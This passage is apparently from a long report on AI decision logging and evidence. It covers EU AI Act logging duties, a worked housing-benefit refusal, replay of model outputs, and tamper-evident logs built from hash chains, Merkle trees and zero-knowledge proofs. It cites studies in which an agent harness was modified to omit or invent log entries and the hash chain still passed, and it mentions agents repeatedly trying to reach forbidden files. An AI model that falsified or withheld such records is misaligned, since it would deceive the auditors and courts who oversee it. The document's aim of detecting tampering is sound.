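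A log is also of little use if nobody can find it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover their AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### The international logging standard

A technical standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is supposed to give engineers the missing detail. If the EU cites the European version in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

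ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2025), which national standards bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026, describes common logging capabilities for AI systems in general, without prescribing a log for each industry. Events that can trigger an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their outcomes, signs of an attack or of bias, and human interventions. An entry can contain the time, the component that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data themselves and a severity rating. The technical documentation must justify the choice of events and the precision of the timestamps, and specify how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. Whether a system with a full memory overwrites its oldest entries or stops recording new ones determines which evidence is lost.

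The draft makes risk the main criterion for choosing which events to log. This keeps logs to a manageable size, but they may omit harms that the supplier's risk assessment missed. The draft's introduction says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and that a companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, which is meant to connect the technical rules to the Act, had reached public consultation. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. The catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC draft gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, which would leave suppliers less than six months before the duties apply to Annex III systems.

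### A log entry for one refusal

Suppose an AI system refuses housing benefit to a household of three with an income of €1,450 a month and rent of €180 a week (€780 a month). The system looks up the rent limit for the district, calculates a score between 0 and 1, and refuses anyone who scores below 0.50. A useful record of this refusal might look as follows.

| Field | Entry for application 4,117 | Question it helps to answer |
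|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2028, 10:42:07 | Which benefit rules and rent limits applied at that moment? |
| Input as the clerk typed it | Income €1,450 a month; rent €180 a week; three people | Did the clerk enter what the applicant had stated? |
| Input as the model received it | Income €1,450 a month; rent €180 a month; three people | Did the software change any facts on the way to the model? |
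| Model version | Version 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of its weights | Which model should an expert test? |
| Settings | Refuse below 0.50; setting approved by the head of benefits in January | How strict was the system, and who decided that? |
| Data retrieved | District rent limits, January 2028 edition, with a copy of the line used | Did the system use the right outside information? |
| Output | Score 0.41; refuse | What did the system recommend, and how close was the case? |
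| Official's action | Clerk 27 opened the case at 10:44:10 and confirmed the refusal at 10:44:19; no reason entered | Did a person examine the case, and who can explain it? |
| Later correction | 7 July 2028: appeal allowed, rent changed to €780 a month, arrears paid | What did the office find wrong, and did it put it right? |

An investigator who compares the two input fields will see within a minute that the software treated a weekly rent as a monthly one. A log with only the typed input or only the converted input would not show this mistake. An investigator who had only the converted input would have to find the original form, because €180 a month is a possible rent.

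The fingerprint in the version field is a short code calculated from the model's weights file, and it changes if anyone alters that file. Without it, an investigator has to trust that the model the supplier now calls "version 3.2" is the one used to refuse the household. The record needs a copy of the rent limit, rather than a link, because the office may update its table every January and the link would then lead to the new figure.

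The correction should be a new entry that leaves the old one intact, because overwriting €180 with €780 would erase the evidence of the fault. Article 12 does not mention tampering, but *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-evident logs among the things an assessor should check. Techniques such as hash chains can make later changes detectable.

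### What people and organisations did

Most of the fields above describe the system itself, but many causes of a wrong refusal are decisions people made, such as buying the system, choosing the past cases it learned from and setting the threshold at 0.50. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that records should cover the whole process, from commissioning the system to the consequences of its decisions and any later investigation. They call a process reviewable if its records let others examine both individual decisions and the process that produced them.

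The idea comes from English administrative law. A judge who reviews a public body's decision looks at how officials reached it, for instance whether they had the power to decide and considered the relevant facts. An account of how the model weighed income against rent may be irrelevant to that review. If the office bought the system to prioritise applications and later let it refuse people, the important record is the memo that changed its use.

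Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", in which the people who build or use a system don't think to record organisational steps. A duty to log automatically does little about this, because software cannot record a meeting at which managers chose a threshold. The office needs to keep dated records of such decisions separately, and the log should refer to them, as the settings field does.

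Keeping more organisational records also partly addresses the problem of trade secrecy. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property law protected it. The supplier's rights would be a much weaker reason to withhold the agency's own notes on why it chose the system and how it tested it. But extra pages can also make important information harder to find, so Cobbe and colleagues want each record to suit the court, regulator or auditor likely to read it.

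The official's action is the hardest step to record well. In the example, the clerk confirmed the refusal nine seconds after opening the case. If most refusals show similar times, the human check is probably a formality. One short interval proves little, since the clerk may have read the paper file beforehand. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, proposes a detailed scheme for recording automated decisions but acknowledges that the record alone cannot show whether a human review was real or ceremonial. The office could require clerks to write a reason for every case, but they may soon paste the same sentence each time. It could also log which documents they open, but that is also surveillance of staff.

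### Replaying a decision

An expert can test a decision by running the same model on the recorded input. This is fairly easy for the housing model, which turns a few numbers into a score. With the same weights, software and numbers, it should return 0.41 again. But if the supplier replaced it with a system built on a large language model that reads applicants' letters and payslips, the same letter could lead to a refusal one day and an approval the next.

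Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely one.

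Outputs can differ even at a temperature of zero, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. The chips that run language models may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how many other users' requests they are handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the rounding difference can change which one ranks as more likely, and the text then continues from a different token.

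Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a large language model the same question 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. When they changed the software so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the order of calculation, all 1,000 answers were identical. The modified software ran more slowly, so a supplier has a commercial reason not to use it.

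To come close to an exact replay, the supplier has to store

- the full text that the model received, including hidden instructions and earlier messages
- the documents and search results that the system retrieved, as they were at the time
- the exact weights, or a version name that the model's developer never reuses
- the temperature, the other settings and the seed, which is the number from which the software generates its random choices
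- the versions of the software and the type of chip.

It also has to keep the original output, since a replay may never reproduce it.

A supplier that rents its model cannot store the weights, and the developer may withdraw the model before an appeal is over. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined this dependence with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They point out that the firm building the high-risk system is responsible for its compliance but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. A contract could require the developer to keep old versions available as long as the logs exist, but a local housing supplier has little bargaining power against the largest AI companies.

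When an exact replay is impossible, an expert can run the case many times. If 70 of 100 runs end in refusal, chance probably played a part in the original result. An applicant would want to know that, although whether it amounts to a defect is a separate question.

A perfect replay shows only that the system would do the same thing again. Replaying application 4,117 from the clerk's typed input would reproduce the misread rent along with the refusal. Solozobov observes that many logs contain enough data to replay a decision but not enough to judge whether the process was appropriate. He gives the example of a fraud check that scores a payment at 0.72 and lets it through because human review starts at 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator must determine whether the model scored it badly or the threshold was wrong for that kind of payment, which requires a record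 of the threshold and the reasons for it.

### When several agents share a task

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often using other software, and can hand parts of the work to other agents. In the housing office, a coordinating agent might pass the applicant's papers to an agent that reads documents, get the rent limit from another company's agent, and send the results to an agent that drafts the decision. If the document agent reports the weekly rent as a monthly one, the drafting agent will refuse the application for reasons that look sound. Neither its log nor that of the agent that supplied the rent limit will contain an error.

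Solozobov describes three breaks in such systems: decision diffusion, evidence fragmentation and responsibility ambiguity. In the housing case, no single step is the decision, the evidence is spread over several logs, and it is unclear which company is responsible for the result. He scored four kinds of system on whether they could supply six groups of information, such as the context of a decision, its logic and any human override. Systems with fixed rules supplied five of the six by design, while systems of agents supplied none.

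One researcher assigned this score using his own scheme, without measuring working systems. It may be too pessimistic for an office that runs all its agents itself and can record every message between them. It seems more realistic when the agents belong to different companies that each keep records in their own format.

Software engineers already use a partial remedy on large websites, where one click can involve dozens of programs. The first program gives the request an identifier, and every other program records that identifier in its log entries, along with the name of the program that called it. If the housing agents did this, an investigator could collect all the entries for application 4,117 and put them in order. The agents would also have to record the messages they exchanged, since these entries would otherwise show which agent passed work to which, but not what it passed on.

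All the companies would have to keep their logs for the same length of time. If the rent-limit company deletes its entries after 30 days, most of the office's six months of records will lack that step. The ISO/IEC draft requires traceability between separate entries only where it is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible, so the office would be wise to require traceability in its contracts.

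### What recorders in cars store

Carmakers have installed event data recorders for decades, and EU law has required them in all new cars since July 2024. UN Regulation No. 157 requires an additional recorder in cars that can drive themselves in their lane.

| | Event data recorder | Recorder for automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How did the car move before and during a crash? | Was the driver or the system in control? |
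| When it stores data | When the car detects a crash | When the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or has a serious failure |
| What it stores | Speed, braking, use of the accelerator, seat belts and airbags | The event, its date and time, the reason where relevant, and the software version |
| What it need not store | Images, sound and location | Images, the objects that the software detected, and its reasons for steering or braking |

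Event data recorders in cars keep very little data. The US rules originally required five seconds of speed data before a crash, recorded twice a second. In December 2024 the American road safety regulator extended this to 20 seconds, recorded ten times a second, for future models. This raises the number of readings from about 10 to about 200. The longer record can show whether a driver began to brake well before the crash or only at the last moment.

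Neither recorder would show why automated software failed to avoid someone. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but had repeatedly changed its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and had lost track of where she was heading with each change. Investigators knew this because Uber's test system kept its own detailed data.

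A car can limit its recording to a few seconds because a sudden change in speed signals a crash. A wrongful refusal produces no such signal. The refusal of application 4,117 at 10:42 on 3 March looked like any other, and the office learned of the mistake only in July. A benefit system therefore has to record ordinary decisions too, which creates a larger privacy problem.

### Privacy, storage and deletion

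The entry for application 4,117 shows a family's income and rent, and that the office refused it help. A year's log is a list of people with money problems, which would be valuable to a fraudster. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, calls the Act's six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. To keep logs longer, the office will need its own reason, such as the deadline for court claims.

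Storage costs are a weaker argument for short logs, at least in this office. If each entry takes up 2 kilobytes, 20,000 applications a year need 40 megabytes. Adding 5 megabytes of scanned documents to each application brings the total to about 100 gigabytes, which still fits on a cheap disk. With entries of the same size, a service that handles a billion requests a day would fill about 365 terabytes in six months. Cars with several cameras have a similar problem, and the ISO/IEC draft adds that logging can slow a system down.

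An operator can reduce both problems by recording some cases in less detail. Solozobov's scheme has three levels, from a few required fields to a complete record. The housing office might keep full entries for all refusals, scores near the threshold and cases where a clerk overruled the system, along with a random tenth of approvals. The random sample would let it estimate how often the system wrongly approves people, but would be much less useful in a dispute about one person. If the office later demands its money back from someone it wrongly approved, there is a 90% chance that no full record of the decision exists.

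The office can also record a case number in the log instead of a name, and have a different department hold the list that links numbers to names. An auditor can then study thousands of refusals without knowing whose they are, and the office can still find an affected family when it discovers a fault. The law still treats such entries as personal data because someone can reconnect them to names, and an unusual combination of income and household size may identify a family even without the list. If the office encrypts each person's entries with a separate key, it can later delete them by destroying every copy of the key, which makes them unreadable even in old backups.

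Deletion schedules can vary by case as well as by type of data. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires data on who was controlling an automated car to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The housing office could similarly delete an entry after six months unless the applicant had appealed. But many people never appeal, and some faults take a long time to find. If the office takes nine months to discover the weekly-rent fault, which causes 100 wrong decisions a year, the fault will have harmed 75 households by then. The office will have deleted the entries for the first 25, except for those who appealed, so it will owe money to people it can no longer identify from its log.

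A better schedule would delete the scanned letters and payslips soon after the appeal deadline, but keep the two input fields, the model version, the score and the result until the deadline for court claims. The list of names would have to be kept just as long, under stricter access rules. The office should not hold the only copy of that list or of the encryption keys, because it could then destroy evidence of its own mistakes and justify this as data protection.

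## Making records hard to alter or leave out

The log entry for application 4,117 contains the evidence that the supplier's software misread a weekly rent as a monthly one. If the supplier runs the server that stores the log, one of its administrators could change what the clerk typed from "€180 a week" to "€180 a month", making the mistake look like the clerk's. An ordinary log can be edited like any other file, and intruders often rewrite logs to hide what they did. Cryptographers have known for decades how to make such changes detectable.

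### Fingerprints and chains

A hash function produces fingerprints like the one the log entry stores for the model's weights. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

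Storing a fingerprint beside each record achieves little, because anyone who changes the record can calculate a new fingerprint for it. A hash chain therefore feeds each fingerprint into the next. If H is the hash function, rₙ is record number n and ‖ means "joined to", then

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ n ‖ rₙ)

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses a chain of this kind. Its checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break and whether a missing number or a changed record caused it.

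Suppose the housing system keeps such a chain, and the administrator alters the refusal of 3 March after the appeal succeeds in July.

1. The administrator changes "a week" to "a month" and nothing else. Anyone who recalculates the entry's fingerprint gets a different code from the stored one.
2. The administrator replaces the stored fingerprint as well. The next entry now fails the check, because its fingerprint depends on the old code.
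3. The administrator recalculates every later fingerprint, about 7,000 of them. This takes less than a second, and the chain is consistent again.
4. An auditor asks the regulator for the fingerprint that the office sent it on the evening of 3 March. It does not match the rewritten log.

Without step 4, the administrator would have succeeded. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) tested this on a log of 10,000 events. When they edited or deleted an entry without repairing the chain, the chain alone exposed the change at nine positions out of ten. It missed the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. When they wrote a complete, internally consistent alternative history, only a comparison with fingerprints published outside the system exposed it, and it did so every time.

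### Checking one record without seeing the rest

An auditor who recalculates the whole chain needs the whole log, which contains thousands of other families' incomes. With a Merkle tree, the auditor doesn't need the whole log. To build the tree, the system fingerprints each record, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, remains.

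With eight records, the office can prove that record 3 is in the log by handing over the record and three fingerprints: L₄, which belongs to record 4, N₁₂, which covers records 1 and 2, and N₅₈, which covers records 5 to 8. The checker then calculates

L₃ = H(r₃)

N₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)

N₁₄ = H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄)

root = H(N₁₄ ‖ N₅₈)

and compares the result with the root that the regulator holds. Doubling the number of records adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A log of n records needs log₂ n of them, rounded up, which is 3 for 8 records, 15 for the office's 20,000 applications a year and 20 for a million. Twenty fingerprints take up 640 bytes.

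The extra fingerprints reveal almost nothing about other applicants, as long as each record includes a long random number. Without one, a neighbour who knew a family's size and rent could try every plausible income until the fingerprint matched.

A system can also build a separate tree for each day and chain the roots together. If Mₜ is the root of day t's tree, Bindschaedler and colleagues' method gives

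Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Anyone who removes a whole day's log then leaves a gap that the next day's value exposes.

### Fixing the log at a date

The housing office decides about 80 applications each working day. Every evening it could send that day's 32-byte value to someone outside the office, who would learn nothing about the applicants from it.

| Where the office lodges the value | Whom a reader must trust | When this is enough |
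|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own write-once storage | The supplier | Internal checks |
| A regulator, or a timestamping authority that signs the value together with the time | That body | Both sides of a dispute accept the same third party |
| A transparency log, a public list like those that record website security certificates | The log's operator and the people who monitor it | Many organisations already use the same list |
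| A public blockchain | The network that runs it | The two sides trust no common third party |

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log kept by the operator still requires trust in the operator. A blockchain removes that requirement, but a housing office in a country with a working regulator has little need for one. At the fees that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, 250 daily entries would cost about $1,700 a year on the main Ethereum network and less than a dollar on a cheaper network built on top of it, so cost is not the main obstacle.

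The supplier can still change an entry undetected until the office sends that evening's value. Sending a value every hour would shorten this period. A mismatch shows only that something in the day's log changed. The auditor needs a copy from elsewhere to find out which entry changed and what it originally contained. If the supplier deletes the whole log, the regulator's 32-byte value proves that a log existed but can't be used to recover the refusals recorded in it.

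Sensitive data can be lawfully deleted without breaking the chain. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the chain covers a fingerprint of each record's sensitive contents instead of the contents, so the office could erase an applicant's payslips and still prove that it had made the decision.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

A genuine log does not by itself prove procedural regularity, which means that the same fixed rule was used in every case. Kroll and colleagues combine cryptographic commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to prove this without publishing the rule.

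A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The office joins its secret rule p to a long random number k and publishes the fingerprint:

A = H(p ‖ k)

Nobody can work out the rule from A, and the office can't later produce a different rule that matches A. If a court orders the office to reveal the rule, the office hands over p and k, and anyone can recalculate A.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he is convinced, but he still doesn't know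 which ball is red.

Similar methods work for calculations. The office publishes A before it receives any applications. For each applicant i, it then publishes a commitment Bᵢ to the facts xᵢ and a commitment Cᵢ to the result yᵢ, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the facts in Bᵢ, gives the result in Cᵢ:

p(xᵢ) = yᵢ

Every applicant's proof refers to the same A, so the office cannot have used a different rule for one of them. The office also fixed the rule before it knew who would apply, so it could not have aimed the rule at a particular family. If the office gives each applicant the random numbers for her own two commitments, she can check what they contain. The household in application 4,117 would see a rent of €180 a month in its commitment and could object at once.

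The same technique can prove selected facts about the rule, for example that the result would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. Kroll and colleagues also consider decisions that involve chance, such as an office picking applications at random for fraud checks. The office could repeat the draw until it got the names it wanted. It can give up control of the outcome by committing to a secret number in advance and later combining that number with one from a public draw. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes similar tools for government records kept under secret rules, with safeguards against back-dating and a way to account for deletions.

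### What the proofs cost

Proving that a calculation was done correctly usually takes at least 1,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself, because the prover has to add demanding cryptography to every elementary step, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026).

Proving that a result came from a large model is still slow, although the systems have improved. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) took 599 seconds to prove a result from GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019, compared with 3,601 seconds for an earlier system. Checking the proof took 12 seconds. The tests used a server with 4 terabytes of memory. For Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, Anchuri and colleagues report that a specialised system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds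 to check it. If one such proof were enough for each housing decision, 20,000 decisions would keep one machine busy for 90 days. A benefit office could manage that, but it would be too slow for a chatbot with millions of users. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by the layers of the model so that many machines can work on it at once, which shortens the wait without reducing the total work.

Anchuri and colleagues cut the proving time to milliseconds by checking only a sample. The supplier records all the model's intermediate values in a Merkle tree, which would reveal any later change to them. The checker then follows a random path from the output back to the input and recalculates each value on that path using the values that feed into it. In their experiments, this method caught suppliers that had run a substantially different model, such as a cheaper one in place of the one an auditor had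 approved. The method might miss a small change. It also reveals some of the model's internal values, so a supplier worried about trade secrets may refuse to use it.

Proving how the housing office's simple scoring model was trained should take much less computation. Many organisations build such models with XGBoost, a method that adds up the results of many small decision trees. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first system for proving that an XGBoost model came from a stated training method and a fixed dataset, while hiding both the model and the data. Ordinary rounding can differ between machines, so the system had to use different arithmetic, but accuracy stayed within 1% of standard XGBoost. On a simpler type of model, the system was three to six times as fast as its closest predecessor. The checker has to take part in an exchange with the supplier,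 so a proof that convinces the regulator would not by itself convince an applicant.

Proofs of training for language models are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion weights, but it calculates proving time by adding up measurements of separate operations rather than measuring it over a full training run.

### A recorder for AI agents

Recording what a system did, without proving that each calculation was correct, avoids most of this overhead. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) uses Merkle trees to record what AI agents do on a person's own computer. Zhang argues that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of this activity, and built a program called PunkGo to keep it.

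Agents submit each action to PunkGo, which checks that the agent has permission and has not used up its budget. It then adds a numbered entry to the log, updates the tree and returns a receipt with the entry's position and fingerprint. The owner can require human approval for certain actions, and PunkGo logs both the request and the answer.

On a desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to process an action, a negligible delay for an agent that may wait seconds for a language model to reply. It handled about 400 actions a second. With 10,000 entries in the log, proving that one was present took 14 fingerprints, or 448 bytes, and about 19 milliseconds. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical because PunkGo reloads all its stored fingerprints whenever it adds an entry. Zhang expects better programming to fix this.

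In one test, agents attempted 20 actions. PunkGo recorded the 15 it permitted but not the five it blocked. An investigator would want to know about those five, since repeated attempts to reach forbidden files are a warning sign. PunkGo also doesn't check whether an agent's account of work done elsewhere on the computer is true.

Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could stop PunkGo, change the entries and rebuild the tree. Detecting this would require sending the tree's roots to an outside party, which PunkGo does not yet do. The design therefore protects an owner from an untrustworthy agent, but in the housing office, the party with a reason to alter the log also controls the machine.

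### False entries, missing entries and bad rules

A hash chain does not show whether an entry was false when it was recorded. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified a harness (the program that runs an AI agent and writes its log) to record falsehoods from the start. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in 14 others. The harness's hash chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

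Missing entries are even harder to deal with. Suppose two offices have identical logs of three refusals, all of which followed the rules. The first office made only those three, but the second also made a fourth that broke its rules and never logged it. Anyone who reads only the logs must reach the same verdict on both offices, so they can't certify that either one always followed its rules. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this formally and shows that signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the fingerprints don't help, because an entry that nobody wrote changes none of them. However, one reliable record of a breach is enough to show that an office broke its rules.

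Entries can go missing without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, had dropped some of the model's requests from its records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model made several requests at once, the harness rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection, so the records looked complete.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues gave AI examiners both original records and records with a single alteration. One examiner noticed 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another noticed 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Panels of three people noticed 37% of the altered records.

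Even a complete and truthful log cannot show that the rule was good. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code, so technical tools alone will not prevent discrimination.

### Ways to notice what is missing

If log entries are numbered consecutively, a gap reveals that a numbered entry was removed, but a decision that was never logged leaves no gap. The numbers are more useful if they are assigned outside the system, for instance by the front desk as each application arrives. If the log then jumps from 4,116 to 4,118, the office received application 4,117 but has no record of what happened to it.

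A receipt gives the applicant her own evidence. The refusal letter could include the entry's fingerprint, and after the office closed that day's tree, she could download the 15 or fewer fingerprints that link it to the root. If the supplier later changed the entry, she could use the receipt to show exactly which entry had changed. She would also need to compare her root with the regulator's, because a dishonest supplier could keep one log for applicants and another for auditors. Receipts do little for people who lose the letter or never get one.

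The most thorough remedy tested so far is a second recorder. Dai and colleagues placed one outside the harness. It logged all messages to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They compared this log with the harness's own record in both directions. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check in this way.

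A second recorder needs to capture information before it can be altered. In another test, the harness changed a failed result to a passed one before the model saw it, so the log of messages also showed a pass. The log of processes revealed the change in all 11 runs where this happened. Likewise, a second recorder in the housing system would miss the misread rent if it received the figure only after the software had converted it, so it would have to record what the clerk typed.

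Someone must also check the second record. Dai and colleagues assumed that the operator of their recorder was honest, but they tested this against copies held by the company that provided the model, and all 708 copies matched. Zhao recommends that guidance for AI agents require a named second writer for every type of consequential action. The housing office's post room may already be one. If it sent 6,000 refusal letters and the log contains 5,960 refusals, 40 are missing from the log.

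Independent hardware could make the recorder harder to bypass. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a fingerprint of its code, which an outsider can compare with the published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest sending all of an agent's actions through such a program, but they have not built this. A stolen signing key would defeat it, and so would any route around the protected program. The office would still have to make sure its clerks didn't refuse people over the phone without entering their applications.

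## Who can obtain the records in a legal dispute

The log could show that the software misread the rent in application 4,117, but it is on the supplier's server. The household has only a refusal letter and its own copy of the form. If the household sues, it will first have to make the office or the supplier hand over the log entry.

In a lawsuit, the person who makes a claim usually has the burden of proving it. In an English or American civil court, this means showing that each necessary fact is more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, or if there is none, the claimant loses. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of proof and must meet a much higher standard. A missing record hurts the side with the burden, which in a civil case about an AI system has often never controlled the record.

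Disclosure, which Americans call discovery, lets one side in a dispute make the other hand over evidence. It goes furthest in the United States, where each party can demand documents and question witnesses before the trial if the material is relevant and the cost is proportionate to the case. Courts in much of continental Europe expect each side to bring its own evidence, and often order a party to produce a document only if the other side can describe it fairly precisely. A household that has never seen the log would not know to ask for both the rent as typed and the rent as converted.

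When evidence is missing, courts can also apply a presumption, which means they treat a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. This can decide a case in which neither side has much evidence.

### Needing evidence to get evidence

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied how companies and public bodies resist disclosure. They began with cases they knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports, then followed citations from case to case and searched legal databases with AI tools. They found 13 cases or groups of related cases, nearly all American. Some concern older automated systems, because few lawsuits about recent AI have reached a final judgment. This method can identify arguments against disclosure but can't show how often they succeed, since well-known cases may be unusual and courts settle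 many disclosure disputes in orders that are hard to find.

| Argument against access | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A general description is enough | Houston's schools used secret software to score teachers and gave them an outline of the method | The court disagreed, but left the software maker's trade secrets alone |
| A person made the decision | The insurer State Farm uses nearly two dozen automated tools but says that staff decide each claim | The court let the gathering of evidence continue |
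| The information is a trade secret | Meta withheld the mix of data used to train its Llama models | Meta did not have to reveal the mix |
| Other people's privacy is at stake | Michigan's unemployment agency cited a confidentiality law to protect claimants' files | The court ordered the agency to produce them |
| Disclosure costs too much | The same agency estimated $1.5 million for reviewing contractors' emails | The court rejected the argument |
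| The records no longer exist | Canada's immigration department deletes the spreadsheets its visa officers work from every day | The court held that the applicants did not need them |

Cen and colleagues describe how the arguments combine into a "Catch-22". A claimant can't show that the evidence is necessary without seeing it, and the company doesn't have to disclose it until the claimant shows that it's necessary. They call the result the "privatization of proof".

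Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of hiring software, saying its tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. The judge considered such timing good enough evidence of automated screening to let the case proceed. Mobley's lawyers then asked for the data Workday had used to check one tool for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The court accepted this, although the lawyers pointed to a Workday fact sheet that mentioned statistical tests for bias on the same tool.

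They also asked who had applied for the jobs and who had advanced. Workday answered that this information belonged to the employers, but the employers sent the lawyers back to Workday, which stores it on its servers. The household could have the same problem if the housing office and its supplier each claimed that the other controlled the log.

Companies fairly reply that without some threshold, anyone could file a weak claim and then search a competitor's files for a better one, and defendants would settle bad claims to avoid the expense. But it is hard to decide how much a claimant can reasonably know at the start. From October 2013 to August 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS accused people of unemployment fraud with no human involved. State auditors later reviewed more than 22,000 of its findings and concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. That error rate was the most important fact,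 but nobody outside the state's unemployment agency could have known it at the time, because an accused person could see only the finding against them.

The Michigan agency's case also shows how a party can make disclosure slower than necessary. The agency proposed to open each claimant's record on screen, print the pages and scan them. The lawyers seeking the records argued that a single database query would extract them all. The court wanted technical advice before deciding who was right, but would not let the agency use its control of the data to choose the most burdensome method. Some contractors' mailboxes were gone, and the agency had lost some of these after its duty to preserve evidence began. A class action in the state courts ended in 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

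Claimants can sometimes obtain detailed records. In Idaho, disabled people challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets, and the court required the state to disclose the formula's weights, its training data and each person's inputs and results. The state had built the formula itself, and it was fairly simple. The claimants also asked for tests of its accuracy, but the state had never run any.

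Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. A court would first ask whether claimants can already prove their case, and whether they could prove it if they had everything the company has. It would continue only if the answers were no and yes. It would then compare the requested access with the minimum needed to reproduce the basic facts of the claim:

B(requested) / R(requested) ≥ B(minimum) / R(minimum)

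B is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way, and R is the company's risk, or its possible loss multiplied by the chance of that loss. Finally, the company could offer a substitute that is just as useful and no worse on this ratio.

Suppose the household's minimum is permission to run invented cases through the housing system. Imitating this access would cost €50,000, and granting it would create a 1% chance of exposing a secret worth €1 million. The expected loss is €10,000, so the ratio of cost to expected loss is 5. Full source code would cost €200,000 to imitate, but the chance of exposure would be 10% and the expected loss €100,000. The ratio is only 2, so the request fails. The test gives claimants a guaranteed minimum, which they lack now. But courts would have to take most of these figures from the company, and part of the reasoning is still circular,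 because the first step requires a judge to guess what hidden evidence would prove.

### One DNA program in two courts

The longest series of such disputes concerns TrueAllele, a program that analyses mixed or very small DNA samples. It calculates how much better the sample fits a suspect than it fits an unrelated person. The prosecution, which has the burden of proof, relies on the program, and the defendant wants the source code to look for mistakes. The prosecution doesn't have the code either, because the maker, Cybergenetics, keeps it secret.

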